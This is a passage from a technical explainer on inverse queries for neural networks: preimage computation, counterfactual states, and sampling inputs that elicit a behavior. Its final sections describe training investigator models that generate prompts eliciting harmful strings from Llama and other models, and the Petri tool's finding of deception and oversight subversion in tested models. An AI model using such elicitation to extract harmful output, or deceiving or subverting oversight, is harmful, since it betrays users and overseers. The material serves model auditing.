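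Convolutional networks are harder because they apply the same small filters all over the image and so have many more neurons. The first layer of the network in Björklund and colleagues' experiment has 28,800 neurons. They used 32×32-pixel photographs of traffic signs, with randomly placed patches of 3×3 to 6×6 pixels. With a ten-minute limit and a 90% coverage target, PREMAP2 completed 70% of the cases for the convolutional network and 85% for a fully connected one. The original PREMAP, which they first had to adapt to convolutions, completed 36% for the convolutional network and 50% for the fully connected one.

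Patches don't have to be rectangular. In one example, a pixelated triangle on a stop sign could take any brightness between the original and pure white, to imitate a sunbeam.

These results cover far less than the set of all images that a network classifies as a stop sign. Even a 6×6 color patch lets only 108 of the image's 3,072 numbers vary. Each result also applies to only one photograph with the patch in one place, whereas a braking car's camera records a different image in every frame.

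Preimages of patches can also show which parts of an image matter. Björklund and colleagues moved a 4×4 patch across a speed limit sign and, at each position, estimated the share of patches that preserved the classification. This share dropped slightly near the digit 5, which distinguishes the sign from other speed limits. In a larger test, they found no patch at any position that changed the answer for about a fifth of the images, so the method could not rank the pixels in those images.

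### Weighting states by how often they occur

The condition v > d + 1 covers 95% of the braking network's preimage by volume, which counts every state equally. Suppose instead that half of a car's encounters are spread evenly over gaps below 2 metres and speeds below 2 m/s, as in slow traffic, and the other half over the whole region. Weighted by how often the car encounters each state, the condition covers only 54% of the preimage, because most of the braking states it misses are slow ones at short gaps.

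PREMAP2 lets the user attach a weight w(x) to each sample for this purpose. If a few samples carry most of the weight, the estimate becomes unreliable. A standard check is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

When all the weights are equal, this is the number of samples. PREMAP2 can also resample its data to compute confidence intervals for the estimated volumes. With 2,000 samples per subregion, most intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

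Björklund and colleagues used weights, with a statistical model of the population as the prior, to test whether an income classifier treats men and women alike. For a network with five inputs, PREMAP2 on average put the share of women classified as high earners between 0.511 and 0.532, and the share of men between 0.669 and 0.685. The researchers conclude that the network violates a parity threshold, which they give as a difference of 0.15. But these bounds guarantee a difference of only 0.137, so the conclusion doesn't follow if the threshold applies to the difference. The weighted samples were also only about as informative as 4% to 7% as many unweighted ones, so the third decimal place is doubtful.

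### Boxes found by sampling

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, use random sampling instead of linear bounds. Their method, ε-ProVe, runs the network on random states from a box. If the network shows the behavior in all of them, the method adds the box to the answer. If it shows the behavior in none, the method discards the box. If it shows the behavior in only some, the method halves the box and tests both halves, down to a minimum size.

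Each accepted box is certified, as in the previous section, to have a purity of at least R with a stated confidence. The number of samples needed per box depends on the number of boxes. Each box needs about 3,216 samples for 99.9% confidence that 10,000 boxes all have a purity of at least 99.5%, and Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe returned 335 boxes in 0.4 seconds. The boxes filled 78.5% of the region, and an exact count, which took almost four hours, gave 79.1%. ε-ProVe was also tested on an ACAS Xu rule about distant, slower intruders. Reluplex had refuted the rule for nearly all the networks it checked, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a rule. In one of the networks, ε-ProVe's boxes covered 97.5% of the rule's region after 27 seconds, and a million random samples put the share where the rule holds at 99.25%. The rule is false for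 that network, but the refutation alone does not show how close it comes to being true.

The method's coverage theorem is weak. If the preimage can be divided into boxes at least k times as wide as the smallest box allowed, then ε-ProVe captures at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10 and a navigation robot with 22 inputs, this guarantees 0.7%. The theorem doesn't apply to a preimage with a slanted edge, like the braking network's, because it can't be divided into such boxes. Actual coverage is far higher than the guarantee. For one of the robot's networks, the boxes filled 64.7% of the region, while the preimage filled an estimated 67.6%.

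*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) introduces RF-ProVe, a method that aims for fewer boxes. It runs the network on 20,000 random states and labels each one by whether the behavior occurs. It then uses these labeled states to train a random forest, a collection of decision trees each fitted to a different random part of the data. Every leaf that contains only states with the behavior becomes a candidate box. The method draws 1,379 new states from each candidate box and keeps the box only if the behavior occurs in all of them. It continues tree by tree until the kept boxes together reach the desired coverage.

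RF-ProVe thus answers an inverse query entirely by forward sampling and rule learning. Its answer is also easy to read because the trees are five levels deep, so each box is a rule with at most five conditions, such as limits on altitude or speed. In comparison, a PREMAP polytope for VCAS can have eight inequalities that each involve more than one input, in addition to the limits of its subregion.

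Marzari and colleagues ran all the methods in the next table on one machine. They aimed for 90% coverage on VCAS and Dubins rejoin and 75% on Lunar Lander. The error is the share of the returned set where the behavior doesn't occur.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0 | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
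| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0 | 85 s |
| Lunar Lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Lunar Lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

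On Dubins rejoin, only RF-ProVe reached the target, and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. RF-ProVe was not the fastest on Lunar Lander, but it never needed more pieces than the other methods. Much of its accuracy comes from the resampling step. Without resampling, RF-ProVe returned 308 boxes for Dubins rejoin with an error of 3.4%, because many leaves that looked pure contained too few sampled states to reveal the exceptions.

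RF-ProVe's formal guarantees are looser than its results suggest. The 1,379 samples give 99.9% confidence for one box. As with the rules read off a tree, testing many boxes requires more samples, and 2,757 per box would keep that confidence for 1,000 boxes together. The method also accepts a leaf without new samples if it contains enough of the training states, even though those states were used to produce the leaf. The coverage theorem would require more than 10¹⁵ training samples for Dubins rejoin. These gaps seem to have caused no problems in the experiments, where the measured errors stayed below the permitted 0.5%. But that 0.5% could include every encounter of one rare kind, which can't happen in a PREMAP polytope.

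### Going back several steps

A preimage concerns one decision. To find the states from which a car will get into trouble later, one also has to know what each action does. If U is a set of bad states and E(s, a) is again the state that follows action a in state s, the states one step before U are

Pre(U) = ⋃ₐ ( π⁻¹(a) ∩ {s : E(s, a) ∈ U} )

For each action, Pre(U) contains the states where the policy takes that action and the action leads into U. Applying Pre repeatedly, going back one more step each time, is called *backward reachability*.

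Let U be all states with a gap under 1 metre, and suppose the braking network decides every tenth of a second. If the car coasts, the gap shrinks by v/10, so the car enters U when v > 10(d − 1). For gaps between 1 and 2 metres, the car coasts only if v ≤ 2d − 1. Outside U, both conditions hold only in a small triangle of states with gaps between 1 and 1.125 metres and speeds up to 1.25 m/s, so the car can coast into U only from there. The same calculation for the braking states, using the strength of the brakes, gives the rest of Pre(U).

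When the motion is linear, every set in this calculation is a union of polytopes, but the number of polytopes can multiply with each step. Most methods therefore over-approximate, and the excess from one step enlarges the target for the next. Over-approximate sets can still prove safety, because if no possible starting state lies in any of them, the car can't reach U within the number of steps computed. If one does, the result may be a false alarm. Bak and Tran used a grid of rounded inputs to avoid this problem.

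INVPROP was designed with backward reachability in mind. Zhang and colleagues describe PREMAP as competitive with INVPROP on controllers, but the comparisons they report there cover single decisions. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues classify both tools as step-wise and find no standard benchmarks for verification over several steps, so the table above has no multi-step counterpart.

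## Finding the smallest change that alters the action

Someone investigating a single incident usually needs much less than a complete preimage. Suppose a car was 6 metres from an obstacle, closing at 5 m/s, and didn't brake. The investigator wants to know what would have had to be different for it to brake. A *counterfactual state* gives one answer. It is a state close to the original one in which the policy acts differently. Formally, a counterfactual state for s is a solution s′ of

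minimize dist(s, s′) subject to π(s′) ≠ π(s)

The targeted form requires a particular action instead, π(s′) = a′. The two forms are the same for the braking network because it has only two actions. ACAS Xu has five advisories, so the nearest state with a different advisory may have "weak left" when the investigator asked about "strong right". Both forms are inverse queries for an answer close to a known case, unlike searches with no starting state.

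The braking network brakes when ReLU(v − d) + ReLU(2 − d) − 1 is positive. At d = 6 and v = 5, both ReLUs return 0 and the score is −1. For gaps of at least 2 metres, the network brakes when v > d + 1. The nearest point on that boundary is d = 5, v = 6, at a distance of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. The score there is 0, so braking starts just past that point, for example at d = 4.99, v = 6.01. All braking states with gaps under 2 metres are more than 4 units away.

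### Searching with a penalty

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals for people affected by automated decisions, such as a refused loan. They replace the constraint with a penalty and solve

min over s′, max over λ: λ(f(s′) − y′)² + dist(s, s′)

Here f is the model's score and y′ is the target score. In practice, one solves for s′ with λ fixed, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to y′.

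For the car at (6, 5), let y′ = 0 and use squared distance. With λ = 1, the minimum is (6, 5) itself. With λ = 10 it is about (5.05, 5.95), and with λ = 100 about (5.005, 5.995), so the solutions approach (5, 6). However, gradient descent started at (6, 5) would never find them, because both ReLUs are off there. Small changes in gap or speed don't affect the score, so the penalty has no slope. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result, which helps but doesn't guarantee the nearest answer.

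If the car brakes just beyond (5, 6), the rule "the car doesn't brake anywhere within distance r of (6, 5)" is false for any r noticeably above √2. This sets an upper limit on how far the current behavior extends in all directions. A poor search might return (4, 8) instead. The car does brake there, but that only gives a limit of about 3.6. Proving that no closer counterfactual exists requires showing that the car doesn't brake anywhere nearer, which is a forward query and needs a verifier or an exhaustive search.

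A single counterfactual also gives little information about the features it leaves unchanged. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For the two black students in their example, the counterfactuals changed the student's race, which is evidence that the predictions depended on it. When race could take only its two valid values, the counterfactuals for the three white students did not change it. Wachter and colleagues point out that this is no evidence that race was irrelevant to those students' predictions.

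### Searching outward from a state

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, use an exhaustive search for policies whose states consist of a few separate features with discrete values. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical features, plus 1 for each categorical feature that differs. Two states are neighbors if their distance is 1. The search only needs to run the policy:

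1. Put the starting state in a queue.
2. Take the first state from the queue and ask the policy for its action.
3. If the action is the same as in the starting state, add the state to the region and put its unvisited neighbors in the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and don't search beyond it.
5. Continue until the queue is empty, then select the recorded counterfactuals nearest to the starting state.

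Breadth-first search finds the smallest change that alters the action by checking nearer states before more distant ones. It returns all of the minimal counterfactuals and the *robustness region*, which is the connected set of states around the starting state with the same action. Unlike gradient descent, it guarantees that no closer counterfactual exists among the states the features can describe.

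The main test was Taxi, a standard task in which a taxi on a 5×5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives to another. The taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination give 500 states. In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's landmark and a fully trained network chooses "pick up". The region for this state contains 3 states, which differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one cell or the passenger to another landmark makes the network drive instead. In another state, the network drives south toward the passenger, and the region contains 125 states. A half-trained network drives north in that state, away from the passenger, and any single change alters its action.

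Elashkin and Grumberg interpret the small pickup region as precision, since picking up is only right in a few situations. In a second task, crossing an empty room to reach a goal, they interpret a region of 2 states around "move forward" as brittleness. Both readings are plausible, but we can't tell precision from brittleness by the size of the region unless we already know where the action is correct.

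The regions are sound as part of a behavioral specification, however their size is interpreted, because the search checks the policy's action in every state it includes. Each region under-approximates the action's preimage, leaving out any states with the same action that aren't connected to the starting state. But a region is a list of states, so someone still has to turn 125 states into a readable rule. Taxi also doesn't show much about the method's efficiency, because 500 queries are enough to tabulate the whole policy.

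For larger state spaces, the cutoff version stops at the distance where it finds the first counterfactual. It still returns all the minimal counterfactuals, but it returns only the part of the region within that distance. Suppose the braking network's inputs are whole numbers. From (6, 5), the cutoff version would query the 25 states within three steps and find that the car brakes in four of them: (6, 8), (5, 7), (4, 6) and (3, 5). With ten numerical features, up to 1,561 states lie within three steps, and with a hundred features about 1.35 million do. The method is therefore practical when there are few features or the nearest counterfactual is very close. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that the answers are only as meaningful as the features, which makes raw pixels a poor choice.

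### Pictures of changed game states

An agent that plays Atari games may receive four frames of 80×80 pixels, or 25,600 numbers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only five methods that explain agents through counterfactual states, and three of them use generative networks, which learn to produce new images.

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) train an encoder to compress a game frame into 16 numbers that contain as little information as possible about the agent's action. A generator learns to rebuild the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. To make a counterfactual, the method searches the agent's internal representation for a nearby point that favors the desired action. It gives the generator the action probabilities at that point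 and the original 16 numbers. The generator produces a similar frame in which the features linked to the action have changed.

In the main study, 60 people who were not experts in machine learning compared two agents playing Space Invaders. The agents had similar scores, but one couldn't see its own ship. After watching videos, 57% of one group identified the flawed agent, and nobody could name the flaw. After seeing counterfactual pictures, 90% identified the agent and 60% named the flaw. The other group instead saw the most similar real frame in which the agent had acted differently, taken from 25 million recorded steps. The share of this group who identified the flawed agent fell from 63% to 47%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Even in such a large record, the closest real frame often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways.

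This was a favorable test, because the ship did not move in any of the flawed agent's pictures. Olson and colleagues also used a different training setting for that agent to make the changes in its pictures more visible. The generator's training does not directly reward frames that change the agent's action. When Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, gave frames generated this way back to agents, only 17% to 28% led to the intended action.

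Their own method treats the problem as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. It sorts recorded frames by the agent's action and trains a generator to turn a frame from one group into a frame that appears to belong to another. A second network classifies the result as real or generated and predicts which action it belongs to. The training objective also requires that translating the frame back restores the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. Depending on the agent, 46% to 70% of the generated frames produced the intended action. The agents take four consecutive frames as input, so for this test the researchers repeated each generated frame four times, which meant the input contained no motion.

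Huber and colleagues then asked 81 people which objects mattered most to three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. They averaged 0.8 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' counterfactual pictures, and 1.65 with the new ones. The pictures didn't help people choose the right agent for a given goal, and people who saw them were no more satisfied than those who didn't.

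About half of the new method's pictures failed to produce the intended action when tested on the agents in this study. The pictures still helped people form a better general impression of what each agent responded to, but a behavioral specification can't include a picture until someone has run the agent on it. This check takes a single query, so a user can easily discard the failures.

### Changing actions instead of states

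With continuous actions, the condition π(s′) ≠ π(s) is too weak, because almost any change in the state slightly alters a motor's torque. The target has to be a behavior, such as "torque above 0.5".

Most work on continuous actions and on sequences of actions instead keeps the starting state fixed and looks for a small change to the actions that would have led to a better result. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) measure the change in each action relative to its original size and train a new policy to earn more reward with little total change. In an insulin-dosing example, slightly different doses over one hour raised the reward from 12.8 to 13.7. On Lunar Lander, their method found a better sequence for 81% of the test sequences, compared with 61% when they ran the original policy again.

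In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) instead limit the number of actions that may change. They applied this to records of 73 patients in therapy for depression, where the actions were the themes of weekly sessions. For most patients the estimated improvement was small, but for 20% it was more than 3%. In *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023) change the policy itself until it reaches a chosen return. These methods can suggest how to improve a treatment plan or a controller, but they don't describe when the existing policy takes a given action.

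### Changed states that may never occur

The smallest change to an image that alters a network's output is often too small to see. Wachter and colleagues note that an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change that makes a network misclassify an image, is essentially a counterfactual. The changed image tends to lie slightly outside the set of real images. Generators avoid invisible changes but can produce impossible scenes. One picture by Olson and colleagues, from a submarine game, shows two submarines though the game only ever has one, and an example in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* has no Ms. Pac-Man.

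A state can also look normal but be unreachable. In Taxi, 96 of the 500 states never occur in play, and STACHE doesn't exclude them. Even a reachable state may not be reachable from the situation under investigation. To get from (6, 5) to (5, 6), the car would have to speed up by 1 m/s in about a fifth of a second. If it coasts instead, with the policy choosing an action every tenth of a second, it first brakes half a second later, at the same speed and a gap of 3.5 metres, which is a larger but more realistic change.

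One remedy is to accept only changed states that the agent can reach from the original through some sequence of actions. The survey describes a method by Gajcin and Dusparic that returns this sequence along with the state. This approach requires a model of the environment or many trial runs, and it excludes changes the agent can't bring about, such as a pedestrian wearing different clothes. Using only recorded states ensures that they can occur, but Olson and colleagues' comparison shows that the nearest one can be far from the original.

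Elashkin and Grumberg include unreachable states to examine the policy's logic in situations that normal operation wouldn't produce. This seems reasonable for a specification of the network alone, since "it brakes in this state" is true whether or not the state ever arises. An unreachable state matters to a claim about risk on the road only if a sensor fault or an attacker could produce the same input.

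In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) object more broadly that the definition used for classifiers doesn't carry over directly to agents, whose actions also depend on goals and plans. An agent with a different goal might act differently in the same state, which matters for explaining why an agent acted as it did. But once training has fixed the policy, any goal that can still vary is part of either its input or its memory, and one can include both in the state.

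### Different distances and equally near answers

The nearest counterfactual depends on how distance is measured, including the choice of units. If speed is measured in km/h instead of m/s, a speed change counts 3.6 times as much. The nearest boundary point to (6, 5) then moves from (5, 6) to about (4.14, 5.14), with speed still written in m/s. This changes the explanation for the lack of braking from equal parts gap and speed to almost entirely the gap.

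Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in the law school data. They looked for the smallest change that would give an exactly average prediction to a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With ordinary squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. For another student, the required grade average was −1.6. Grade averages vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades added little to the distance. When they scaled each feature by its spread in the data, the first student's answer became a grade average of 3.0 and an exam score of 34.

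They recommend measuring distance by adding up the absolute changes in the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (the median distance of its values from their median). Minimizing this distance tends to change only a few features, and here it left the grades at 3.1. They suggest starting with it and adapting it to the task, since no distance suits every purpose. The choice of distance affects which counterfactual is nearest, but not whether the policy acts differently there.

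Summing absolute changes often produces ties. In the original units, the boundary points (6, 7), (5, 6) and (4, 5) are all exactly 2 units from (6, 5), as is every boundary point between them. An investigator who receives only (6, 7) would conclude that the car was too slow to trigger braking, while one who receives only (4, 5) would conclude that it was too far away. Wachter and colleagues suggest reporting several answers, which they obtain from the random restarts. STACHE returns all the ties, but there can be many, and the number also grows for action sequences. Tsirtsis and colleagues found fewer than ten distinct answers per patient when up to four sessions could change, but many more in simulations with greater uncertainty.

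### Minimal changes and sufficient conditions

Another way to organize many answers is to record only which features change, without their new values. Suppose a car brakes if a pedestrian is ahead and near, or if the driver presses the pedal. At the moment, all three conditions hold and the car brakes. Changing just one of them doesn't stop it. There are two minimal sets of changes that do:

- the pedestrian and the pedal
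- the nearness and the pedal

There are also two minimal sets of facts that guarantee braking whatever the remaining facts are, which are the abductive explanations from the section on checking rules:

- the pedestrian and the nearness
- the pedal

Each minimal sufficient set contains at least one feature from every minimal change, and removing any feature from the set would leave some minimal change unrepresented. Such a set is called a *minimal hitting set* of the minimal changes. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal changes, and that the minimal changes are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets.

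This is because, as noted earlier for abductive explanations, a set of features guarantees the action exactly when every change that alters the action involves at least one of them.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature belongs to some minimal change exactly when it belongs to some minimal sufficient set. The complete list of minimal changes can therefore show that a feature was irrelevant to a decision, which a single counterfactual can't do. If race appears in none of the minimal changes for a student, it appears in none of the minimal sufficient sets either. The list must be complete because the nearest counterfactuals alone may omit minimal changes that are far away or involve many features.

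The duality can also speed up the search for the shortest sufficient condition. In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) report that finding the minimal changes and then their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for that condition directly. They extend both definitions to policies that act over several steps, and count a change only if each changed state can follow from the one before. This excludes some of the impossible states that a one-step search allows. Checking such a change directly means giving the solver a copy of the network for every step, which can increase the running time exponentially, so they also developed methods that check fewer steps at once.

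An incomplete list of changes can produce a false rule. If the search in the braking car example finds only the joint change to the pedestrian and the pedal, then "a pedestrian is ahead" by itself hits every change on the list. The resulting rule, that the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is ahead, fails when the pedestrian is distant and the driver isn't pressing the pedal.

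## Searching for scenes and prompts that elicit a behavior

Counterfactual search starts from a known state and looks for the nearest change that alters the action. An auditor often has no such state and knows only the behavior, such as a car failing to brake or a chatbot threatening a user. For small controllers, PREMAP and similar tools can return the inputs that produce the behavior as polytopes, but this approach fails for prompts. A small research model discussed below has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows more than 10¹⁵⁴ inputs of 33 tokens. Nobody can write a manageable list of inequalities that describes which of these inputs produce a given reply. A search can still return examples, but the auditor must first decide which examples it should return.

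### Sampling from the posterior

Bayes' rule gives one answer:

p(x | behavior) ∝ p(x) · p(behavior | x)

The *prior* p(x) is how often input x occurs in a setting the user chooses. Multiplying it by the probability that the policy shows the behavior on x, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1 over all inputs, gives the *posterior*. This is the distribution of inputs one would find by collecting all the cases in that setting where the behavior occurred. For a deterministic policy, the probability of the behavior is 1 inside the preimage and 0 outside it, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the preimage and rescaled.

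Suppose a car's encounters with pedestrians fall into three groups:

| Encounter | Share of encounters | Chance of not braking | Product | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective strips | 0.1% | 90% | 0.0009 | 45% |
| Heavy rain | 10% | 0.9% | 0.0009 | 45% |
| All others | 89.9% | 0.022% | 0.0002 | 10% |

A search for one witness can stop at any failure, while a search for the highest chance of failure returns only pedestrians wearing strips. Sampling from the posterior returns strips and rain about equally often, so it gives varied witnesses and shows which conditions account for most failures.

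The products add up to 0.002, which is the overall failure rate. Common sampling algorithms never compute this total, because they only compare one input's product with another's. A large and varied collection of witnesses therefore doesn't show how often the behavior occurs, so estimating that rate requires separate methods.

### Image classifiers and robots

*BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) samples from this posterior for image classifiers. The behavior is a target confidence, such as near-certainty that a picture contains a sphere. Very few images give exactly that confidence, so a random walk would almost never land on one. *BAYES-TREX* therefore also accepts images that come close, weighting them by a bell curve centered on the target, so the walk can move toward the target by favoring images with higher weights. With the paper's setting, σ = 0.05, an image at 90% confidence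 has e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times the weight of one at the target of 100%.

The prior keeps the results realistic, because it gives almost no probability to images with artificially altered pixels. Bayes-TrEx changes a description of the scene, including the objects' positions and colors, and renders a new image from it. For handwritten digits and clothing, which have no such description, it varies the input of a generative network trained on real images.

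The classifier detected a sphere with 97.1% confidence in a scene that contained only cylinders and cubes. Removing one small red cylinder lowered this confidence to 0.1%. Booth and colleagues also removed all cubes from the prior, so any scene in which the classifier confidently detected a cube had to be a mistake. They used the same approach to find scenes in which the classifier wrongly detected two cylinders, an error that never occurred with high confidence in 15,000 test images. Errors in test sets can also be misleading, since 60 of 84 confident errors on handwritten digits were mistakes in the labels.

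Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, extended the idea to robots acting in a loop. The input is a whole task, such as a layout of obstacles, and the behavior is a property of the resulting path, such as its length or jerkiness. The sampler works as follows:

1. Start with a random task.
2. Change the task slightly, run the controller on it in simulation and measure the behavior.
3. Multiply the task's prior probability by a weight for how closely the behavior matches the target.
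4. Move to the new task if this product is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two products.
5. Record the current task and return to step 2, usually several thousand times.

(Step 4 needs a correction if some changes are easier to propose than to reverse.) The user sets how strict the match is by choosing roughly what share of ordinary runs should count as showing the behavior.

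In one experiment, a neural network learned to steer a robot from the lower left corner of an arena to the upper right by imitating a path planner. Zhou and colleagues sampled obstacle layouts that lead to a nearly straight path, for both the planner and the network. The planner's layouts had a clear diagonal corridor and were mostly symmetric. The network's paths ran mostly to the left, and many independent restarts gave the same result. The network's architecture doesn't favor either side, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to its training. The network's paths also passed very close to the obstacles. The researchers had smoothed the planner's paths before training on them, which made the paths pass tightly around obstacles, and the network learned to do the same.

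In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues studied a hand-designed controller for a robot arm that often failed to reach its target. They sampled the targets it came closest to reaching and found that all of them were to the left of a divider. This result led them to make the arm keep a greater distance from the divider, which largely fixed the failures on the right.

Zhou and colleagues argue for representative cases over extreme ones. Knowing that a car swerves worst when it meets a farm animal at 60 mph is little use to someone who will only drive it in New York City. But sampling from the prior can miss failures. If the simulator never dresses a pedestrian in reflective strips, sampling will never return such a case, and if it does so once in a million encounters, more common conditions such as rain will dominate the results. A prior that makes unusual conditions more common is better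 for finding rare but serious failures.

### Training a model to write the prompts

The walks described so far start again for each new behavior. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, instead train one language model, the *investigator*, to map any target behavior to prompts that produce it in another model. In the simplest version, the behavior is an exact string y. The investigator, written q(x | y), learns to maximize

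E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ · (entropy of q) + β₂ · E[log p(x)]

The first term rewards prompts that make the target model likely to produce y. The entropy term rewards variety, and the last term rewards natural text, with the target model's own probability for the prompt serving as the prior. When both coefficients are 1, the objective equals

log p(y) − KL(q ‖ p(x | y))

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the posterior. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so a perfectly trained investigator would sample from the posterior.

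In practice, Li and colleagues gave realism much less weight. One experiment used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1, for which the ideal investigator samples in proportion to p(y | x)^1.67 · p(x)^0.17. If two prompts work equally well and one is a million times less natural, the investigator would sample the less natural prompt about a tenth as often as the other.

Training has three stages:

- **Supervised training.** Li and colleagues run the target model on many ordinary prompts, record its responses, and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. Forward queries are cheap, so they can supply as many examples of the inverse task as needed.
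- **Preference optimization.** The investigator proposes several prompts for the same string. The researchers compare how likely each one makes the string and train the investigator to favor the better ones.
- **Diversity rounds.** They repeat the preference stage with a penalty on prompts that the investigators from earlier rounds would have written. The final investigator is a mixture of all the rounds.

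The third stage is needed because preference optimization tends to settle on one strategy, often asking the target to repeat the string. The table shows this for Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, on 574 harmful strings. A string counts as elicited if the best of 25 prompts produced it exactly.

| Investigator | Strings elicited | Entropy of its prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 2.6% | 0.354 |
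| After preference optimization | 98.8% | 0.107 |
| Mixture of four rounds | 97.7% | 3.416 |

Investigators also obtained harmful answers from this model on all 50 requests in a standard test. Prompts developed against it worked on 98% of the requests for a larger model of the same family, but on only 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Li and colleagues replaced the supervised data with synthetic conversations, the prompts still worked on every request for the original target but on none for Claude. The original data came from real users and may have contained attacks people had written, which would explain the difference.

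### From fixed strings to descriptions

An auditor rarely cares about an exact string. For behaviors described in words, Li and colleagues have one model propose a response that fits the description, and the investigator then looks for a prompt that produces this response. Another language model judges whether the target's actual reply fits the description. On 3,600 descriptions of common misconceptions, this method elicited 85% within 25 attempts. Supervised training alone reached 82%, so the later stages added little for this behavior.

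Transluce, a research lab where several of these researchers work, later added an estimate of how often a behavior occurs. In June 2025, Chowdhury (2025) announced the propensity bound (PRBO), a variational lower bound on the probability that a model shows a target behavior. According to Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab uses reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts that elicit behaviors described in ordinary language, and the target models include open-weight Llama and Qwen models.

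The general form of such a bound follows from the identity above. For any way q of choosing inputs,

log p(behavior) ≥ E[log p(behavior | x) + log p(x) − log q(x)]

In the braking example, an investigator that always chooses reflective strips gives a lower bound of 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 on the failure rate. One that chooses strips and rain equally often gives a lower bound of 0.0018, close to the true rate of 0.002. Finding more varied witnesses therefore raises the bound. But the bound only shows that a behavior is at least this common, and only under the chosen prior.

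Other tools search through whole conversations. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri uses an automated agent to talk to the target model over many turns while simulating users and tools. According to The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance*, a researcher writes seed instructions, an auditor model turns each into a scenario, and a judge model scores the transcript. Using 111 seed instructions on 14 models, Anthropic elicited behaviors including deception, subversion of oversight and cooperation with human misuse. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025) reports that Petri identified problems in every model.

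A transcript can show failures that no single prompt would reveal, such as deception that occurs only after a tool returns an unwelcome result. A model's deception rate across these transcripts, say 5%, can help compare it with other models on the same seeds, but it doesn't estimate how often users will encounter deception, because the seed instructions don't represent ordinary use.

An auditor who wants to know which topics a model refuses to discuss needs a complete list. Individual refusals are usually easy to elicit and recognize, so one more example adds little. But a search that branches out from familiar topics may never reach an unexpected one.

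### Estimating rare behaviors

If a behavior is common enough, running the policy on random inputs and counting how often the behavior occurs gives an estimate of its frequency. *Low Probability Estimation* describes the harder case, where compute allows only 10,000 runs and the behavior is rarer than one in 10,000. The count will usually be zero, whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a trillion.

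*Importance sampling* addresses this by making the behavior more common and correcting for the change. Suppose a tester puts reflective strips on half the simulated pedestrians instead of one in a thousand. Each failure with strips then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. If the car fails in 450 of 1,000 simulated encounters, and all 450 failures involve pedestrians with strips, the estimated rate of this type of failure is 450 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0009, as in the table.

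Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. The behavior was having a particular token as the model's top choice. They drew inputs from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, and ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs to obtain the true probabilities. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

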